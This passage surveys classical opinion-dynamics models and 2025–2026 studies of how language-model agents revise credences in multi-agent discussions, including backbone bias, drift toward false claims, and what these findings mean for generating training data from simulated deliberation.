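Self-confidence slows agreement but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each agent gives half its weight to its own previous opinion and divides the other half as $W$ prescribes. Then $\lambda_2$ rises to 0.75 and the halving time to 2.4 rounds, but the group still agrees on 0.35. Even growing self-confidence may not be enough to keep opinions apart. Hegselmann and Krause describe two agents, one that never changes its opinion and another that gives the first less weight every round. If that weight is $1/t$ in round $t$, starting from the second round, the second agent still converges to the first agent's opinion, but a weight of $1/t^2$ falls fast enough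 that the second agent moves only halfway there.

### Attachment to the starting opinion

In DeGroot's model, an agent's first opinion matters only through the opinions that follow from it. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, let whatever produced the first opinion keep acting. The farmer who rejects euthanasia on religious grounds is, after all, still religious in the last round. In its usual simplified form the rule is

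$$x_i(t+1) = g\,x_i(0) + (1-g)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t),$$

where $g$ is the weight on the starting opinion.

With $g = ½$ and the same $W$ as before, the three agents move to 0.05, 0.275 and 0.8 in the first round and change little after that. Their resting places are the opinions that the rule leaves unchanged:

$$\begin{aligned} x_A &= \tfrac14 x_A + \tfrac14 x_B,\\ x_B &= 0.1 + \tfrac18 x_A + \tfrac14 x_B + \tfrac18 x_C,\\ x_C &= \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 x_B + \tfrac14 x_C. \end{aligned}$$

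The solution is about 0.09 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.76 for C. In matrix form, the settled opinions are

$$x(\infty) = g\,[I-(1-g)W]^{-1}x(0),$$

so each one is again a weighted average of the starting opinions, but now every agent has its own set of weights. A's settled opinion is 71% its own starting opinion, 25% B's and 4% C's, which reaches A only through B.

The outcome depends heavily on whether agents hold on to their previous opinion or their first one. All three agents met at 0.35 when each gave half its weight to its previous opinion, but A and C end up 0.67 apart if that half goes to the first opinion instead. If the weight on the first opinion is $g$, their final distance is $2g/(1+g)$, so a weight of 10% leaves a gap of 0.18. As $g$ approaches zero the gap closes, and Friedkin and Johnsen show that DeGroot's model is the limiting case.

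But attachment doesn't always protect diversity. In a connected group, the agents reach consensus only if all those with any attachment to their starting opinion agreed at the outset. A single attached agent meets this condition, so if C alone gives some weight to its starting opinion, all three end at 1. The rule preserves differences because the agents are attached to different opinions. If every agent were instead drawn back to the same position, perhaps one favoured by the backbone model they share, any positive $g$ would bring the whole group to it, wherever the agents began. This is one way to picture model bias, the pull of a backbone towards a position regardless of the starting opinions.

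Hegselmann and Krause repeat an example, from a later paper by the model's two creators, in which people's attachment to their starting opinions produces a partial compromise. Four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third listens to nobody. They settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Without the attachment, the other three would all have moved to 75.

Friedkin and Johnsen used their model to argue that one theory can explain both conformity and conflict. In the model, a dissenter moves towards the rest of the group if the others start with nearly the same opinion, but the others may stay scattered if they start far apart. Friedkin and Johnsen also warned against taking a shift towards the average of one's peers as evidence of a social norm, because the model produces such shifts even in groups with no common view.

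### Ignoring distant opinions

In both of these models A eventually feels the influence of C, however far apart they are. Bounded-confidence models drop this assumption. In the version that Hegselmann and Krause studied, an agent takes the plain average of all opinions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its own, including its own, and ignores the rest:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad I_i(t) = \{\,j : |x_i(t)-x_j(t)| \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

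The basic model has no seating plan. Everyone can hear everyone, and distance in opinion decides who counts.

With a threshold of 0.3, A and B average their opinions and move to 0.1, while C has nobody within reach and stays at 1. Opinions stop changing after one round. Any threshold from 0.2 up to just under 0.8 gives the same result. At 0.8, B can hear C as well and moves to 0.4. All three are then within reach of one another, and a round later they agree on 0.37. A tiny change in the threshold near 0.8 therefore determines whether the group splits permanently or agrees completely.

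Hegselmann and Krause found the same sensitivity in simulations of 625 agents with random starting opinions between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.01, 38 different opinions remained. With 0.15 the agents ended in two camps, and with 0.25 they reached consensus. When they repeated the simulation 50 times at each of 40 thresholds, the outcomes again went from many opinions to two camps to consensus as the threshold rose.

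The two camps are harder to explain than the other outcomes, since the agents start out evenly spread and none of them pushes another away. The split begins at the ends of the scale, where the most extreme agents have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards and bunch up with the agents they meet there. These bunches then attract agents from the thinly populated middle, some to one side and some to the other, until the gap between them is wider than the threshold and can no longer close.

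In one example, six agents start at 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, with a threshold of 0.2. Each is influenced by its immediate neighbours, so the whole group is connected in a chain. After five rounds the chain breaks in the middle, and the agents settle in two groups of three, at about 0.33 and 0.67. The two that started at 0.4 and 0.6 end up further apart, although neither was ever repelled by another agent's opinion. Five agents, also spaced exactly one threshold apart, do reach consensus.

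Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), had agents meet in random pairs instead. If two agents differ by less than a threshold $d$, each moves towards the other by a fraction $\mu$ of the distance between them:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mu(x_j - x_i), \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + \mu(x_i - x_j).$$

Agents whose opinions differ by more than the threshold $d$ don't discuss the matter. For opinions spread between 0 and 1, the number of large clusters is at most about $1/(2d)$, because each cluster draws in agents within $d$ on either side. A threshold of 0.1 allows about five. The number of agents and $\mu$ mainly affect how long the process takes and how much the final opinions vary between runs.

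When meetings are random, their order can determine whether a group reaches agreement. Suppose A, B and C have a threshold of 0.85 and each successful meeting ends at the midpoint. A and C start too far apart to talk. If B meets A first, both move to 0.1, and C is permanently out of reach. If B meets C first, both move to 0.6, all three are within reach of one another, and the group ends in agreement at 0.4. Deffuant and colleagues observed something similar in their large populations, where agents who started roughly midway between two emerging clusters could end up in either.

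They also placed agents on a square grid and let each one talk only to its four neighbours. At the higher thresholds most of the grid agreed, but a few isolated extremists survived, which was much less common when anyone could meet anyone. In another version the agents held yes-or-no opinions on a list of subjects and talked only if they disagreed on few enough of them. At low thresholds the population broke into clusters, but one cluster's answers couldn't be predicted from another's, so the population was fragmented rather than polarized.

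Agents can also listen further in one direction than the other. Hegselmann and Krause found that if all agents listen further upwards than downwards, the consensus moves upwards. If instead the agents on each side listen mostly to those further out on their own side, agreement is harder to reach. With a total listening range of 0.6, agents still reached consensus under a mild bias of this kind, but split into two camps as the bias grew. When the bias was close to its maximum, agents at the two ends stayed where they were and the others gradually moved out to join them.

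### Moving away from distant opinions

All the rules so far include only attraction, but since the early 2000s some modellers have added repulsion. *Polarization on Social Media*, which traces this line of work, describes repulsion as people's tendency to become less similar to those they disagree with or dislike too much.

Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, present an especially simple version. Agents meet in pairs, and close pairs are more likely to interact than distant ones. If the other's opinion lies within a tolerance $T$, the agent moves a fraction $R$ of the way towards it. Otherwise the agent moves the same fraction of the distance away, but never beyond 0 or 1:

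$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i + R(x_j - x_i) & \text{if } |x_i-x_j| \le T,\\ x_i - R(x_j - x_i) & \text{if } |x_i-x_j| > T. \end{cases}$$

An agent at 0.4 with $T = 0.15$ and $R = 0.25$ moves to 0.425 when it hears an opinion of 0.5. If it hears 0.1 instead, it moves away from that opinion, to 0.475. Repulsion is rarer than attraction here because distant agents seldom interact, but each repulsion changes the agent's opinion more.

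Axelrod and colleagues ran this model with 100 agents whose opinions initially clustered around 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.25, about 80 of them soon formed a moderate majority, with roughly ten extremists on each side. This majority did not last, because moderates kept meeting extremists and each encounter pushed them towards the opposite end. In the long run all 100 agents were at the extremes, half on each side, so a shorter simulation would have wrongly suggested a stable centre. With a tolerance of 0.35, the moderate majority began at about 90 and lasted for the whole simulation. The small extreme groups also preserved some variety among the moderates, whose opinions would otherwise have shrunk to a single point. At tolerances of 0.55 and above, the whole population converged.

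In the three-agent example, a tolerance of 0.3 and the same $R$ of 0.25 complete the split. When B reacts to C, which is 0.8 away, it moves down by 0.2 to 0, next to A. If A and B talk first, they draw slightly closer, but encounters with C eventually push both to 0, where they stay.

Under this rule, more contact between opponents can increase polarization, contrary to what many proposals for reducing it assume. Axelrod and colleagues found that even a weak pull back towards one's starting opinion could prevent polarization. The same pull prevented consensus in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, because it keeps people near where they began whichever way others push them.

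Axelrod and colleagues call the evidence for repulsion in people mixed. Researchers have reported it in the US Senate and on social media, but it doesn't always appear in experiments where people discuss a question or exchange opinions. Those experiments are the closest human counterpart to simulated deliberation, so assuming repulsion in a simulation would be risky.

### What the rules take for granted

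The table gives the settled opinions of A, B and C under each rule, with the settings used above.

| Rule | What an agent does with a distant opinion | A, B, C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting opinions | – | 0, 0.2, 1 | 0.43 |
| DeGroot | Averages it in, directly or through others | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0 |
| Friedkin and Johnsen, $g = ½$ | Averages it in, but keeps returning to its first opinion | 0.09, 0.28, 0.76 | 0.28 |
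| Hegselmann and Krause, threshold 0.3 | Ignores it | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 0.42 |
| Axelrod and colleagues, tolerance 0.3 | Moves away from it | 0, 0, 1 | 0.47 |

The standard deviation hardly changes under bounded confidence, although the group goes from three opinions to two. It falls by a third under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, although all three opinions remain distinct. A developer could not tell from either number alone whose view had been lost.

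The most important assumption behind the attractive rules is that opinions stay within the range already present. Every new opinion is an average of existing ones, and an average can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. A group whose members all start between 0.4 and 0.6 can't end at 0.8. These rules therefore exclude group polarization, in which a group moves together towards an extreme. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) reviews models that do produce an extreme consensus, but plain averaging isn't among them. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) points out that bounded confidence keeps the restriction, because it changes only which opinions an agent averages. Repulsion removes the restriction. The agent that moved from 0.4 to 0.475 after hearing 0.1 ended outside the range between the two opinions.

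DeGroot's model also assumes that influence depends on who is speaking, not on what they say. A careful argument and a lazy one have the same effect if they come from the same agent. In bounded-confidence models, the distance between opinions matters, but the reasons behind them don't. If every agent has the same total influence on the group, averaging also keeps the group's mean opinion constant, so any consensus is the mean of the starting opinions. Dhayalkar tested whether opinions stay within their initial range, whether their mean stays constant and whether content has no effect on influence. All three assumptions failed in tests on eight small language models.

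A more basic simplification is to represent each opinion as a single number. In the invented discussion of euthanasia, the final ratings fit an averaging model well because they lie within the original range and the mean is unchanged. But the agents reached those ratings by adding safeguards, so they ended up rating a narrower practice than the one they started with. In a model with one number per agent, the farmer moves from 1 to 4, although he may not have changed his mind about the original question.

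### Choosing a rule for generating data

Suppose a developer wants a single training answer from A, B and C. DeGroot's rule gives 0.35, a position none of them held. Bounded confidence with a threshold of 0.3, followed by a majority vote, gives 0.1, and C's view becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule gives three answers, and the developer has to decide what to do with them. All three cases start from the same opinions, and no agent argues better in one than in another.

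Smaller decisions, such as the seating order, also affect the result. If B and C swap seats, so that C is in the middle of the line, and the weights stay with the seats, DeGroot's rule gives a consensus of 0.55 instead of 0.35. On a yes-or-no scale that divides at 0.5, the swap changes the group's verdict from no to yes.

Developers who run discussions between language models don't write down an update rule, but their instructions and settings also affect how agents revise their opinions. Telling agents to work toward a shared judgment, as Keshmirian and colleagues did, encourages them to give weight to one another's opinions. A prompt that repeats each persona's original position before every turn resembles the attachment to initial opinions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Stable Alignment is closer to DeGroot's self-confident agents, because each agent keeps its latest revised answer in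 memory rather than its first view. These parallels are loose, since a language model may not weigh opinions as instructed, but they suggest that a developer's choice of how agents should handle disagreement determines much of the result.

Research on human groups doesn't provide a correct rule to copy. Flache and colleagues conclude that existing research still doesn't allow reliable predictions of how opinions will develop in a particular real setting. They also warn that seemingly innocent changes to a model's assumptions can profoundly affect its predictions. The choice of rule therefore has to depend on what the answer is for. Averaging makes good sense when experts estimate a quantity that has a true value, such as the future size of the world's population (Hegselmann and Krause's example), because individual errors may partly cancel out. The acceptability of euthanasia has no such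 true value, so a figure of 0.35 isn't an estimate of anything.

The same caution applies to a developer who wants to preserve disagreement. If the rule makes agents keep their starting opinions, the developer's choice of rule produced the remaining diversity, just as it produced the consensus under averaging. A better test is to run the same agents under several rules and see which conclusions hold under all of them. For A, B and C, very little holds except that A never ends above B and B never ends above C.

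## How one language model revises its opinion after hearing another

Researchers measure a language model's update rule by giving an agent an opinion, showing it someone else's, and recording its next answer, for many combinations of opinions. Studies that did this in 2025 and 2026 mostly found that simply averaging the two opinions poorly describes the results. They disagree on what rule should replace averaging, largely because it is hard to tell whether an agent changed its answer because of what it heard or because its backbone model would have moved toward that answer anyway.

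### Reading an opinion from token probabilities

In October 2026 Dhayalkar published an especially large set of measurements, on eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The opinion is a credence, meaning the probability that an agent gives to a claim being true. Simply asking for a percentage adds noise, because a model picks its words partly at random and may write 20 once and 30 the next time. Dhayalkar therefore took the probability that the model gives to every two-digit answer and computed the average:

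$$x = \sum_{n=0}^{99}\frac{n}{99}\,P(n),$$

where $P(n)$ is the probability of the answer $n$. A model that puts 60% on "20" and 40% on "30" has a credence of 0.24.

In each measurement, a short scripted chat shows the model a claim, a percentage that appears to be its own earlier answer, and a message giving another participant's estimate. The model then answers again. Both percentages take seven values from 5 to 95, giving 49 combinations. Dhayalkar tested these combinations with four wordings of the message and 45 claims: 15 truths (octopuses have three hearts), 15 popular myths (goldfish have a three-second memory) and 15 open questions (whether humans will land on Mars before 2040). Including a control in which the prompt only asks the model to reconsider, the experiment had 73,080 exchanges.

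The result of an exchange is the realized weight,

$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's opinion, $x_j$ the one it hears and $x_i'$ its next opinion. An agent at 0.2 that hears 0.6 and moves to 0.3 has a realized weight of 0.25. Averaging always gives a value between 0 and 1. A value above 1 means that the agent overshot its peer, and a negative value means that it moved away.

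### Updates outside the range heard

| Model | Left the range | Left it against the model's own drift | Moved away from the peer | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
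| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

In between a fifth and two thirds of updates, the agent's new opinion fell outside the range between its old opinion and its peer's. This cannot happen under plain averaging or bounded confidence.

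The first column overstates the peer's effect, though, because these models also change their answer when the prompt only asks them to reconsider and no other model has spoken. The second column counts only the updates that left the range in the opposite direction to that change. Llama's share falls from 41.4% to 3.7%, so most of its updates outside the range look like a return to what it would have answered anyway.

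The figures for moving away from the peer need a similar correction but don't have one. Suppose an agent at 0.5 hears 0.8, while its backbone model is biased towards 0.1. The agent moves a tenth of the way towards its peer, which adds 0.03, and a fifth of the way towards the backbone's position, which subtracts 0.08. It ends at 0.45, so its realized weight is −0.17. Dhayalkar's definition counts this as repulsion, even though the peer's message pulled the agent upwards. No averaging matrix can contain a negative weight, as Dhayalkar says, but an averaging rule with an added model bias can produce one even when no agent is repelled by another.

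### How a small drift adds up

The last two columns of the table show how the mean opinion of two agents changes after each has heard the other. If both gave each other's opinion the same weight, the mean would not change. In the two smallest Qwen models it rises by almost the same amount whether the claim is true or false, so the rise can't come from weighing evidence. It may be little more than a tendency to write larger numbers. In Llama the mean rises on true claims and falls on false ones, as it should if the model can tell some true claims from false ones.

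Even a small drift matters if it repeats. When each exchange shifts the mean $m$ by $b$, and $b$ is positive, the mean after $T$ exchanges is

$$m(T) = \min\{1,\ m(0) + Tb\}.$$

With a shift of +0.03 per exchange and a starting mean of 0.3, the group has to move 0.7 to reach the ceiling of 1. Dividing 0.7 by 0.03 gives 23.3, so the group is certain of the claim after 24 exchanges per agent. A group that starts at 0.7 is certain after 10, so the starting opinions affect only how long it takes.

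A constant shift is a crude assumption, because we wouldn't expect a model that favours 0.9 to push a group past it. If each exchange instead closes one twentieth of the remaining distance to 0.9, starting with a shift of 0.03, the same group reaches about 0.72 after 24 exchanges and then slowly approaches 0.9. Its starting opinions still disappear, although it doesn't reach certainty.

Opinions can drift even when the model has no view on the subject. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. One call to the model turned the number into a comment, another turned the comment back into a number, and a fixed formula updated the beliefs of the agents who heard it. Twenty agents discussed an invented policy question, starting from a mean belief of 0.50. When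 agents had almost no attachment to their first opinions, GPT-5.4 agents agreed on 0.50, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on 0.15 and Llama 4 Scout agents on 0.01. The Claude and Llama agents drifted because slight misstatements and misreadings, mostly in one direction, accumulated. When Akbar and colleagues made some agents stubborn, the final beliefs stayed close to the Friedkin–Johnsen predictions.

### From 12 agents to 10,000

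Dhayalkar ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds each, across four claims and four network layouts, to test whether single exchanges predict how a discussion goes. The gap between the highest and lowest opinion grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model. It never grew under DeGroot's rule with the same meetings and starting opinions.

DeGroot's rule predicted the individual revisions of Qwen2.5 3B tolerably well but got the overall result wrong. When the agents discussed a myth, their credence in it fell, while the DeGroot prediction rose towards the starting mean, which the rule has to preserve. A rule interpolated from the measured exchanges was more accurate for all eight models, with DeGroot's error 1.3 to 4 times as large.

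Dhayalkar then used these interpolated rules in place of the models to simulate 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. The 1,620 runs per model varied the network, the starting mean and the share of stubborn agents. Groups based on the two smallest Qwen models became confident of the false claims regardless of the network. The same happened in 83% of the runs for Qwen2.5 7B and 88% of those for Gemma 3 4B. Real groups of 12 using these two models gave consistent results, ending at 0.73 and 0.79 on false claims, while the real Llama groups ended at 0.14. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen rejected the myths that the 7-billion-parameter one accepted.

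The simple drift formula fails for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, whose groups moved up even though each model's average shift on false claims is slightly negative. The average covers 15 myths and every combination of opinions, but the groups discussed only two myths (that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use 10% of their brains) and passed through only some of the combinations. A developer therefore can't predict where a group will end up from one drift figure per model.

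The paper's title says that network topology does not matter. In the large simulations, a standard measure of network connectivity explained none of the variation in the final mean. This does not necessarily contradict classical theory, because that measure predicts how fast a group agrees, and in DeGroot's model the network also has no effect on the mean if all agents have equal influence. But the starting mean also lost much of its influence, which does contradict the theory. For Llama, raising the starting mean by 0.1 raised the final mean by only 0.002.

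### Wording and stubborn agents

The other participant's estimate was worded in one of four ways: neutral, certain (beginning "I'm certain about this one"), hesitant, or neutral but long, to check whether length alone had an effect. In simulations with the same networks, starting opinions and meetings, the final opinions of Qwen2.5 3B groups averaged 0.45 with the neutral wording, 0.30 with the certain one and 0.61 with the hesitant one. The certain wording lowered the final mean for seven of the eight models. These averages mix true and false claims, so they don't show whether confident wording made the groups more accurate. But in a discussion between personas, a confident lawyer and a hesitant farmer could give the same rating and move the group differently.

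Influence also depends on whether the speaker agrees with the listener. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model's changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner that weights advice by its reliability. Opposing advice changed the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal reasoner's, and supporting advice about 1.1 times as much. Bounded-confidence models assume roughly the reverse, that agents are influenced only by opinions close to their own.

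Dhayalkar made up to 10% of the simulated agents stubborn by fixing their credence at 0.95. This moved the final mean by no more than 0.15, but fewer runs reached consensus. The share that did fell from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5 3B and from 100% to 0% for Llama, but only from 100% to 83% for Gemma 3 4B.

Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a group, but this may partly result from defining consensus as a standard deviation below 0.12. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, a group exceeds that limit when 10% of its agents are at 0.95 and the other 90% agree perfectly on any value below 0.55. Such a group would be far from fragmented, since all but a few holdouts agree.

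### Attachment to the first opinion

A single exchange can't show whether an agent keeps returning to its first opinion, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, because the agent has only one earlier opinion. Testing this requires a longer discussion, and two studies of longer discussions reached different conclusions.

In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents discuss "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. Noah is fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge of him. The agents started with stances from strongly positive to strongly negative, and a sentiment classifier turned their messages into numbers. In one version of the experiment, each prompt also repeated the agent's first opinion. He, Zhang and colleagues found that the results were largely consistent with the Friedkin–Johnsen model for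 GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, and fit it poorly only for Mistral Large.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model has about 25 free weights for each group of five agents, and He and colleagues didn't test it on discussions they hadn't used to fit it. Their prompt also told agents to combine others' messages with their own previous opinions, which is close to telling them to average.

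Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, did test their fits on new discussions. Three agents in a ring diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and revised their probabilities over five rounds. The proposed rule adds to averaging a pull towards a hidden position $b_i$, the anchor:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \alpha\sum_{j}\bigl(x_j(k)-x_i(k)\bigr) + \beta_i\bigl(b_i-x_i(k)\bigr),$$

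where the sum runs over the agents that $i$ hears, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ set the strength of the two pulls. With $\beta_i = 0$ this is DeGroot's rule. If the anchor is the agent's first opinion, it is Friedkin–Johnsen.

On held-out discussions, the hidden anchor explained 44% of the variation in Llama 3.1 70B's opinion changes, against about 5% for either classical rule. For Qwen3 32B, it did no better than the classical rules (8% against 10%). For gpt-oss-20b, it did much worse than predicting the average change every time. The pull toward the anchor was equally strong in all three models, but only Llama's anchors lay well outside the range of the starting opinions. In 77% of Llama's discussions, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every agent's starting value, compared with about a quarter of the other two models' discussions.

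Pokharel and Dantu interpret the anchor as the model's internal belief, but this is hard to reconcile with the set-up, because the agents had no personas and their first answers were already the model's own. In one Llama discussion, all three agents started near 0.60 for COVID and climbed to 0.93. An anchor could explain the rise, but the agents could equally have been treating one another's agreement as extra evidence. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchor from the answers alone and that their positive result rests on one model.

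Both studies could be right if agents feel three pulls at once. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted such a rule to groups of 30 agents:

$$x(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{avg}}\,W x(t) + \lambda_0\,x(0) + \lambda_b\,b.$$

The three weights add up to 1, and $b$ is a position that the backbone favours on the topic. If the backbone favours no position, the last term vanishes and the equation reduces to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which would suit a topic such as an invented person called Noah. A model has a lot of prior knowledge about diseases, and the last term can move a group's opinions outside their starting range. Giving the same models both topics with the same prompts would test this explanation, but neither study did so. Akbar and colleagues' invented policy question also shows that using a fictional topic doesn't remove every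 bias.

Probine and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on climate change, vaccines and gun control, and found that the bias term cut the error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88%. The weight on an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance, so repeating the stance doesn't by itself create attachment to it. The estimates by He and colleagues are fairly close. Their agents gave the first opinion an average weight of between 2% and 18%, a very mild form of the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

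The fitted weights show that little of the starting opinion survives. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the first opinion has a weight of 0.04, while the bias, which is 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1, has a weight of 0.29. With these values, a group that starts unanimously at −1 settles at about 0.63 and one that starts unanimously at 1 settles at about 0.87, so personas at opposite ends of the scale would end up nearly the same. The bias term may also include effects of the prompts and of the program that scored the messages, so 0.85 can't be read as a measure of Llama's politics alone.

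### Separating influence from model bias

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured influence by holding the agent's own opinion fixed and varying the neighbour's stated opinion $v$. The coupling gain $\gamma$ is the slope of the agent's next opinion against $v$. It avoids the problem with the realized weight because a pull that is the same whatever the neighbour answers shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. In the earlier example of an agent at 0.5, the coupling gain is 0.1, although the realized weight was −0.17.

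Among five models current in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest coupling gain (0.15), followed by GPT-5.5 (0.18), Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.25), Qwen3.7 Max (0.28) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.43). None of them moved away from a hostile neighbour. This supports the view that much of the repulsion Dhayalkar reported is bias, though these models were also far larger, which could also explain the difference. An impersonal number had about the same effect as another agent's opinion, so the "influence" measured here depends little on whether the opinion comes from another agent.

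Yang also proposes a test for whole groups. The researcher starts the same group from several different means and plots the final mean $m^*$ against the starting mean $m_0$. If the backbone favours a position $p$ and pulls towards it with strength $\eta$, then

$$m^* = (1-\kappa)\,m_0 + \kappa p, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

A slope near 1 with no overall shift means the agents averaged their opinions. A slope near 0 means they ended at the model's position regardless of their initial opinions, so the consensus is an artifact of the model.

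With a pull of 0.1, raising the coupling gain from 0.15 to 0.8 raises $\kappa$ from 0.12 to 0.5. Agents that listen more to one another rely less on their own starting opinions, so those opinions do less to counteract the bias. Prompts that make agents more open-minded could therefore make the outcome more typical of the backbone model.

Groups run on four of the models passed the test on remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, shifting by at most 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But on the claims that vaccines are harmful and that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups fell by 27 to 46 points, DeepSeek groups by 6.5 and 18, and Gemini groups hardly at all. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues attributed consensus among agents to a built-in bias towards accuracy. Yang argues that this holds only for settled facts and only in some models.

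The "artifact" produced the right answer here, while Gemini's faithful averaging did not change the view of agents who believed in a flat Earth. On contested questions, passing the test does not show that agents kept a range of opinions, because the test concerns only the mean. Five agents who all moved to the middle of their opinions on euthanasia would pass.

### Beyond factual claims

Dhayalkar's 45 claims are about facts or predictions, and none is about what people ought to do. The peer's message contains a number but no reasons, so the experiment can't show how a model responds to an argument. As in the classical models, a single number represents the whole opinion.

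*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) covers questions closer to those that matter for alignment. Pairs of agents exchanged arguments for five rounds on 12 statements, including whether abortion should be legal, whether the global distribution of wealth is fair and whether humans have free will. The researchers also asked about the negation of each statement to detect agents that agree with whatever they read. This tendency was strong in Llama 3.1 8B and almost absent in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast.

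In all six models tested, the pull towards the backbone's position on the topic explained more of the opinion change than any other single factor. Most of the change came in the first round or two. The backbone's position was close to the scientific consensus on questions that have one, nearer to neutral on matters of taste, and in between on social and philosophical questions. The other agent's opinion mattered relatively more in GPT-4o mini and Grok, but these two models also changed their opinions least. Brockers and colleagues caution that the other agent's larger share partly reflects a weaker pull towards the backbone's position.

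Measurements on pairs may also be a poor guide to how groups behave. When Yang ran free-text discussions among six agents, the models that had responded least to a single number converged the most. Groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents, the least responsive, ended within about 5 points of one another on average. Groups of DeepSeek agents, the most responsive, stayed widely split, as did Gemini and Qwen groups, with final spreads of 59 to 76 points. How far an agent moved after reading a whole group's written arguments was a better predictor. Across 16 models, groups whose agents moved further in that test ended closer together, with a correlation of −0.70 between distance moved and final spread.

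## Why networks of agents agree, and what they agree on

Populations larger than Yang's groups of six usually agree eventually, but the position they reach often depends little on the opinions they started with.

### Agreement on something other than the average

In experiments published in January 2026, Yazici and colleagues had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss a topic for 80 rounds. The eight topics included euthanasia, veganism, bitcoin and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Each agent started with a random stance (for, neutral or against). In every round it read its neighbours' latest messages and wrote a new one. Its prompt assigned a weight of 80% to its own previous opinion if it was "self-confident" or 60% if it was "open-minded", and divided the rest equally among its neighbours. GPT-5 nano scored every message from −3 (against) to 3 (for), and the researchers rescaled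 the scores to between 0 and 1.

In 50 discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across all 315 discussions, it ended at an average of 0.083, or half a step on the scoring scale. Some of this agreement came from the prompt, which told the agents how to average. When Yazici and colleagues left out the numerical weights, the final spread doubled to 0.165, which is still small for groups that start evenly divided.

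Since the weights are known, DeGroot's model gives an exact forecast of where each group should end up. With three categories (for, neutral and against), the forecasts were right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With two categories, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The topic predicted the outcome better. In 150 further discussions, the groups started with a large majority on one side. Groups that began against bitcoin stayed against it, while groups that began in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards approval instead. A tendency to converge on the truth can't easily explain either result, because people who know the facts about veganism still disagree about it.

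### Why the network predicts the speed but not the result

Although DeGroot's model failed to predict the final opinions, it predicted the time they took to converge. In 110 discussions with different networks and levels of self-confidence, disagreement halved about as fast as the second-largest eigenvalue implies. The rule that Probine and colleagues fitted shows how both results can hold at once. Without its small term for first opinions, and with a weight of $\delta$ on the backbone's favoured position $b$, it becomes

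$$x(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,W x(t) + \delta\, b\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, since every agent feels the same pull. Averaging doesn't change a list of identical numbers, so subtracting $b$ from every opinion gives

$$x(t+1) - b\mathbf{1} = (1-\delta)\,W\,[x(t) - b\mathbf{1}].$$

The pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly now shrinks by a factor of $(1-\delta)|\lambda_2|$ per round, almost the same as before if $\delta$ is small. The pull barely affects the differences between agents because it moves them all towards the same point, $b$. But its effect on their shared position accumulates. The distance between that position and $b$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\delta$ every round until nothing is left of the starting opinions.

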